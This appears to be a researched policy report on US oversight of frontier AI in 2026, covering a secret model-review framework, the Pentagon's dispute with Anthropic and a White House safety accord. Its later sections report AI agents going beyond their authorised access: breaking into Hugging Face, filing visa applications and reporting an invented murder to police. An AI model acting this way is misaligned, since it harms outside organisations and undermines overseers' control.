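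The framework does not cover open-weight models and explicitly leaves them alone after release. Officials told the industry that they might include these models later, according to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Open-weight developers disagree about whether the exemption helps them. It spares them a review, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models, because it depends on cooperation before release (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

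It is unclear whether any company signed the framework. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting "agreed to the proposed arrangement", while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both accounts can be true if the companies accepted the arrangement verbally. The White House has published no list of participants. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate document from September, has six named signatories.

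Even the companies that had read the framework didn't fully understand it. In September, Axios' sources still couldn't say how a developer should approach the government, who would review its model or which models were covered. Some people at the August meeting had complained about the vagueness. Others thought it was natural in a document that officials would revise as the technology changed.

### Attempts to publish it

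The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit watchdog, asked four agencies for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records, and sued the government on 1 September. In its complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through "the secret review process".

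That month Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework itself, the documents that identify trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small news site, describes the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and noted that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. As far as the public record to early December shows, nobody has published the framework's text.

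The government cited three of the act's exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged material such as internal deliberations. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because a White House official, asked about the secrecy on 3 August, had told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" the government didn't have to broadcast them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the framework was not classified. Some passages about the benchmark may be classified, but the agencies would normally have to release the parts that aren't.

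Exemption 5 also looks weak. It mainly protects discussion that comes before a decision, but the White House calls the framework complete and has shown it to outside companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a similar point to the Daily Signal when he filed his own request, calling final agency decisions "textbook public records". A judge may still side with the government, since courts usually defer to agencies on national security.

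The secrecy affects whether a developer can refuse. A company that wasn't at the August meeting can't tell whether officials expect it to take part, and can't evaluate terms it hasn't read. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction is sensible, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from a description of the procedure.

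### Whether it is licensing in practice

Several critics who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have called the scheme licensing or regulation in practice. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Protect Democracy's lawsuit attacked a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. However, The Next Web wrote when Trump signed the order that companies could decline "without penalty", and the law firm Cooley advised clients in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* that the order created no new civil liability.

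The optimists read the order's text correctly. The critics' claim is about practice, and it holds only if developers wait for a signal from officials before releasing a model and if refusing would have credible consequences. Since the order contains no penalty, those consequences would have to come from powers outside it.

#### Do developers wait?

OpenAI announced the general release of GPT-5.6 late on 7 July, after a limited preview that officials had requested. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this on 8 July, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

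The denial was correct as a statement of law about GPT-5.6, but it doesn't contradict the account of what happened, because a company can wait until officials are satisfied without any of them issuing a permission. The official also said the executive order bars mandatory licensing, but clause (c) only rules out section 3 as the source of such a requirement. Anthropic had in fact needed an export licence for Fable 5 until eight days before the official's statement.

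Another official gave a different impression in September. According to a Politico story relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, ONCD, the White House cyber office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. The official said this "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, officials expect to see every new frontier model. But the policy concerns which government tests first, and doesn't show that a company needs approval to release a model to the public.

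Anthropic appears to have complied, since it didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to American organisations. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but this isn't necessarily defiance, because the American tests may have come first.

OpenAI's one-day release of GPT-6.2 in November is the best evidence that developers no longer wait for approval, although outsiders wouldn't know if a review had taken place because the framework is secret. Coverage of the framework doesn't mention any leading American developer that refused a review of a closed model and released it anyway. The clear examples of release without review, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, come from outside the scheme. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

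#### Would refusing cost anything?

It is hard to establish whether a company can refuse a review without consequences, because none is publicly known to have refused one and suffered for it. In the case of Anthropic's withdrawal, officials complained about the company's response to a jailbreak report, and nobody accused it of refusing a review. Other companies could still take the episode as a warning, and the Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress consider how it affected the industry's compliance with the order.

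Other developers could conclude from this that it is wise to keep officials happy, because they can shut down a model in an afternoon, or that cooperation before a launch is of little use, because it doesn't protect a company afterwards. Their behaviour suggests that they reached the first conclusion. By the end of June Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models, and OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6.

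Refusing the review could also create legal risk over time, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It says voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the standard of care, which is what a court expects of a reasonably careful company. If the leading developers all submit their models and one competitor doesn't, somebody harmed by the competitor's model could cite the missing review as evidence of carelessness, even if officials did nothing. The firm also expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations. It made this forecast in June, before anyone had seen the framework, and the forecast is plausible mainly for the few companies that everyone knows to be eligible.

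#### Where would the cost come from?

Export controls are the government's clearest means of putting pressure on a company that refuses review, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. The government is also a large customer and can withhold contracts from a company it is unhappy with.

Criminal law is a less obvious source of pressure to accept the review. Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and mentions AI agents. Ropes & Gray warned companies that they might face legal exposure if their agents go beyond their authorised access. A developer whose agents have done so, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July, has reason to want good relations with the government. No report connects prosecutions to the review, and it would be a serious abuse for officials to link them.

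The evidence supports a weaker claim than Thierer's. Between April and July, the government came close to acting as a licensor towards Anthropic and OpenAI in its dealings over Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The evidence since August shows only that officials expect the leading American developers to submit their closed models, and that export controls are available to the government. There is no public record of a developer submitting a model under the framework and being told it must not release it. A leading developer could probably refuse a review today, but its lawyers would have good reason to advise against it.

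Some of the pressure has since moved to the Accord. On 3 December officials met its signatories and set dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Requests, threats and orders

American law treats a request very differently from an order, and treats a request backed by a threat more like an order.

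| What the official does | What a company risks by saying no | Closest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks, and leaves it there | The official's displeasure | ONCD asks developers to let the American government test new models before UK AISI does |
| Asks, and lets the company know that refusal will bring a penalty | The penalty, perhaps under an unrelated law | Officials press Anthropic by phone to take down Fable 5 on 12 June |
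| Uses a legal power to require or forbid something | Civil or criminal penalties | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic arrives later that day |

The request to limit GPT-5.6 falls between the first two rows. No account describes an official mentioning a penalty to OpenAI. But officials made the request less than two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The government had just penalized a competitor, so officials had little need to threaten OpenAI explicitly.

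#### Acting without a statute

Officials can ask for a review with almost no legal authority, but they need a law to require one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who required every developer to get permission before a release would face the same objection, because Congress has not passed a law licensing AI models. Clause (c) lets the administration avoid this objection.

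Executive Order 14409 names no particular statute as the basis for its review. It relies in general terms on the Constitution and the laws of the United States, which is enough when participation is voluntary. In a September court filing, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the executive branch had claimed "New, Undisclosed Authority" over frontier models. The government's list of withheld records includes a draft order on AI security from 24 May. According to Bot Mutiny, it covers a discussion of legal authorities that involved ONCD and the Justice Department's legal advisers. Officials evidently considered the legal basis before Trump signed the order, but the government is withholding the pages that contain their answer.

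#### Getting informal pressure into court

It is hard for a company to get a judge to review a government request made by phone. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally allows review only of final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), such an action has to affect someone's legal rights or obligations, which a request alone doesn't do. Even a written export-control order is hard to challenge this way, because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of this review. A challenger has to argue that Commerce went beyond the act or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued that Commerce went beyond the act.

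The First Amendment offers another route if the pressure is aimed at speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecutions. A distributor stopped selling the titles, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, treating the notices as censorship even though the commission had no power to ban books and distributors were formally free to ignore it.

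The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the gun-rights group claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Courts in such cases consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient saw the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

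The answers to these questions are mixed for GPT-5.6. Commerce plainly had power over OpenAI, and the company's executives had just seen Commerce use it. But Altman publicly described the talks as collaborative, and there is no evidence that anyone mentioned consequences. OpenAI would have an arguable case but little reason to bring it, because by suing it would lose the goodwill it had delayed a launch to keep.

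An excluded customer would have more reason to sue but a weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued over federal officials' pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing to seek an order against the officials, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, which made it hard to show that the government had caused any particular removal. OpenAI also had its own reasons for a staged release, including unfinished tests of its safeguards. A business left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have to prove that OpenAI would otherwise have included it.

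#### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment argument is available only if releasing a model counts as speech, which courts haven't settled. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the American government used to control as an export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeals judges found that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed the government's permission before they could speak. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

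Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. Researchers study them, but people don't read billions of numbers to learn what the author thinks. A chatbot's answers look more like speech, but it isn't clear whose. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

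Even if a model is partly speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what the model does. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the program was a form of speech but allowed the law to restrict its function. On this reasoning, a review limited to hacking ability, like the one in the executive order, would be fairly easy to defend. The vaguer test in the August framework would be harder to defend, because officials could use "national security risks" to object to a model's answers about politics or war.

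Developers that publish their model weights probably have the best free-speech case, because releasing weights most resembles publishing code. The August framework does not apply to them, so they currently have nothing to challenge. The companies that officials expect to submit models run them as hosted services. Those companies would have a weaker speech claim and more to lose from a quarrel with the Commerce Department.

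## The state as customer and co-developer

A government can influence a model by buying it, even without a law about AI. The US government is a large customer with unusual needs, so it can ask for a version with weaker safeguards, a copy that runs on its classified networks, or a promise that the company won't forbid any lawful use. If the company refuses, the government can buy from a rival. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further and tried to stop Anthropic's other customers from dealing with it.

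### What a contract can change

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), safeguards on the commercial service detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

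Ordinary safeguards can hinder official work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its work.

The main limit on military customers was the contract. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon's platform partners use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking. The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

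A government also gains influence as a customer because the developer has so much to lose. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Defence contractors also build Claude into their own products, and Anthropic estimated that losing all these contractors and the federal agencies would reduce its revenue by several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

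The Pentagon can also set the same term for all its AI suppliers. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. For a developer that wants these contracts, the clause works much like a regulation, but Hegseth introduced it with only a memo.

### The uses Anthropic would not permit

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged arguments and draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March.

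Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. His objection to surveillance was partly legal. AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't rule them out. For example, if an agency can lawfully obtain scattered records about millions of people, a model could assemble them into a profile of each person.

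The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting on 4 December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. This was a reasonable complaint, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

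Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

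Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, having already offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, to choose between doing business with the Pentagon and with Anthropic, in which it has invested billions.

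### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the deal still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. To uphold these limits, it relied on existing law and policy, and on running the models in the cloud with its own safety filters. After heavy criticism, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early March that the contract would explicitly bar intentional surveillance of Americans. He added that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate change to the contract to use OpenAI's services.

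In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was an angry competitor, but a contract that forbids only what the law forbids gives the supplier little ground to object if government lawyers read the law broadly. Still, OpenAI's filters gave it some practical control, which Anthropic lacked once the Pentagon had installed Claude on its own systems.

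Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Hegseth's claim fits the clause he had ordered into every contract, although outsiders haven't seen the full agreements.

### Changing supplier and punishing one

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. A customer may leave because of price, quality or contract terms. It can also control what goes into the products it buys, so the Pentagon could reasonably tell a contractor not to build Claude into a missile. But if the Pentagon forbids the same contractor to use Claude for its payroll, it is using its power over the contractor to hurt Anthropic, because that ban doesn't protect any military system.

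Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, made a similar distinction. Courts let the government restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of the general public, because it has operations to run. In her August order, Lin held that this leeway didn't extend to the measures against Anthropic, because they reached agencies with no military role and private deals unrelated to the government. She called the ban on contractors a secondary boycott, and the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

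The government's lawyers also gave the label a much narrower meaning than Hegseth had. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Contractors could even use it to write military software, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

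But Hegseth never withdrew his post. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. An unlawful boycott can therefore do a lot of damage before a court stops it.

### Two courts

Hegseth made two designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March.

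| | San Francisco, Judge Lin | Washington, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the military's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal procurement |
| Early ruling | 26 March: Lin blocks the measures while the case continues | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
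| Latest step | Ruling still in effect | Anthropic seeks a rehearing by the full court |

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that they should have told the company their concerns and let it respond before acting. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, but government lawyers later dropped this claim because Anthropic lacks the access to do so.

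They argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also pointed out that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

In April, judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, weighed a financial loss to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

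In September Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in ruling for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought its motives didn't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could fear that it would add more. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

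The difference comes mainly from the wording of the two laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to include simply controlling how the product works. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

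Katsas's worry has some technical basis, because testers could miss a restriction that developers have trained into a model if it shows up only in rare situations, whereas a buyer can read a restriction in a contract. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. On the majority's reading, the defence secretary could probably designate any frontier developer after a quarrel over contract terms.

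Anthropic argues more broadly in its petition for rehearing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This goes too far, since some contractors sell goods, such as boots, that they can't reprogram, but it is close to true of AI companies.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier the military depends on can't keep control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to label Anthropic a security risk.

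The September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while other agencies may still use Anthropic's products. By early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse battlefield data. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

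Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is limited evidence for a forecast.

### Other agencies kept working with Anthropic

The rest of the government didn't treat Anthropic as a saboteur. Offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products in early March, but CAISI, part of the same department, had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company by 5 May. NASA ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the time of Trump's order but reportedly began deploying Mythos in April.

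Although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, it was reportedly deploying Mythos too. Lin's order cites these dealings as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. The NSA's networks are among the most sensitive in the country, and an agency that believed Anthropic might poison its models would be unlikely to start by deploying them there, even if, as a defender of the Pentagon could argue, scanning software for flaws is less dangerous than helping to run a war.

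### When the tester is also a user

The NSA's director decides which models fall under Trump's June order. The agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it would most like to use the models it judges most dangerous.

A government's role as customer and co-developer could distort its judgement of the models. An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to rate it above the threshold, because that can bring early access. An agency that spies on foreign networks also benefits if foreign defenders lack the best tool for finding their own weaknesses. The NSA was using Mythos when it pushed for export controls on Anthropic. It may have understood the danger better than anyone else, or it may have been acting in its own interest. Either motive would lead to the same request, so outsiders can't tell which it was.

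The conflict could also affect what happens to a test's findings. If a model under review found a security flaw in a router that both American hospitals and a foreign ministry use, the NSA's defenders would want to warn the manufacturer, while its spies would want to keep the flaw unpatched. A committee of several agencies, for which the NSA provides the secretariat, decides such cases under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. A committee that discusses flaws individually couldn't keep up with the thousands that Glasswing's partners found.

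Both worries have precedents. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret until someone stole its tool for exploiting it, and in 2017 attackers used that tool in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that disrupted British hospitals. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in an encryption standard published by NIST, the agency that now houses CAISI. NIST later withdrew the suspect method. Outside cryptographers had been suspicious for years because they could read the standard, but they can't examine the NSA's benchmark for AI models, which is classified.

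The best argument for giving the NSA this job is that few people elsewhere in government understand hacking as well. But an agency that doesn't conduct hacking operations could make the decision, with NSA experts advising it. The June order reverses these roles, and its rules for the 30-day review mainly protect the developer's secrets. Banning the NSA from using the model in its own operations during the review, and keeping logs that an outside inspector could check, would address the conflict of interest more directly. No public evidence shows that the NSA has misused a review.

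### Building models together

A government can also help build a model by contributing something that the company can't easily get elsewhere. The largest American effort is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories into one platform, where researchers will train models for science and build agents that plan and run experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

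The order directs the department to set rules on who can use the platform and who owns the results. This gives officials a say over any model that depends on the platform, but not over the launch of a general chatbot that a company trains on its own computers.

Some joint projects are closer to the companies' main products. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from innocent ones. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The company needed the government's help because the information about which questions are dangerous is largely secret. In June Anthropic also offered to set up joint research teams with the government.

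Disputes over other matters can disrupt this kind of work, so a government that cuts off a supplier can also lose that supplier's help with safety. After Trump's February order, the nuclear agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

The US government can also buy shares in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised the company as grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the stake gives it little formal control.

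A golden share, which carries a veto over particular decisions, can give a government more power than a much larger ordinary stake. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, when it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the firm, and can use it to block a move of the headquarters, for example. A golden share in a frontier developer could include a veto over releases, which would let the government act as that company's licensor without any licensing law.

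### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation means that the state gradually gains control over companies through contracts, security rules, oversight and sometimes shares, while the companies stay in private hands. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, predicted in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would control AI companies in this way. Soft nationalisation would be much cheaper than full nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

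Some people want the state to take a larger role. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private companies can't protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies. He expected a government-led project by 2027 or 2028, with developers working for the state much as defence contractors do. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of thinking.

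Several elements of soft nationalisation already exist, but no single state project does.

| Element | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Government testing before release | In use, by agreement with developers |
| Power to force a model offline | Commerce used it against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Contracts that allow any lawful use | Pentagon policy since January 2026 |
| Orders that compel a company to supply a model | Hegseth raised the possibility in February 2026 |
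| Public shares | Stakes in Intel and other industrial companies since 2025 |
| Shared government computing | Under construction in the Genesis Mission, for science |
| One state-led project to build the strongest models | Proposal only |

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and might provoke it to sabotage the project. Rivals could also feel threatened by what private companies build, so the argument is strongest against a project that openly aims at dominance.

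Forethought, a research group, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the American AGI projects wouldn't end the race with China and might not make the models more secure. A merger would also leave the government with a single supplier. In February 2026 the Pentagon could turn from Anthropic to OpenAI within hours because the two were separate companies.

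## Audits and incident reports under the White House accord

Since September 2026 the White House has also supervised the safety commitments of the leading AI developers. It has brought the companies together, recorded their commitments and agreed dates with them. The main result so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September.

Officials learn less under the Accord than they do from government testing. When CAISSI or UK AISI tests a model, government employees see how it behaves. Under the Accord, companies monitor their own models and hire outsiders to check the monitoring, so officials learn only what the companies or those outsiders tell them. The promises are also weaker than a legal duty. A regulator may take a company that breaks a law to court, but a signatory that hires no auditor faces only the administration's displeasure, unless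 officials punish it with an unrelated power.

The Accord applies while a company is still training a model, so it covers models that the company never releases. Pre-release review under the June executive order misses those models, which caused some of the trouble that led to the Accord.

### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was the first in a series of incidents that *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes as systems slipping out of their constraints. Other companies then looked through their own records. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) traces the agreement to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. One of OpenAI's admissions concerned an Australian government website, according to *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement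 with four firms* (ITPro). When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute which incidents belong in that count.

More of Anthropic's incidents became public in October. One of its test models had sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website between May and August. A model had also reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police. The State Department processed none of the applications, and nobody broke into its systems. The harm was small, but the company's controls had failed to keep its agents away from real organisations.

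### What six companies signed

President Trump signed the accord, as did Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft, which lets CAISSI test its models, did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which has four "layers of controls and audits".

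CNA reported that administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced dates for each layer. The White House's list of attendees included SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
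| Internal team | Make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors oversee the controls and receive reports from both teams | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

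The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg told reporters the Accord was "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

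The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, might be able to enforce some of the promises under an existing law that lets it act against companies that deceive the public. It has used this power against firms that broke their published privacy promises. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", the word in the September text. It could much more easily establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, so the dates make the Accord slightly more enforceable. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and Trump didn't include it when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

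### The order of the same day

Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that Congress could adopt. The order is not the Accord's legal basis. Its full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, mentions neither the Accord nor any duty for developers.

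Until someone replaces it, the definition of "super intelligence" is the one federal law gives for artificial intelligence, so the term in government documents covers even an ordinary spam filter. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system that far surpasses people at nearly everything, and no signatory has claimed to have built one.

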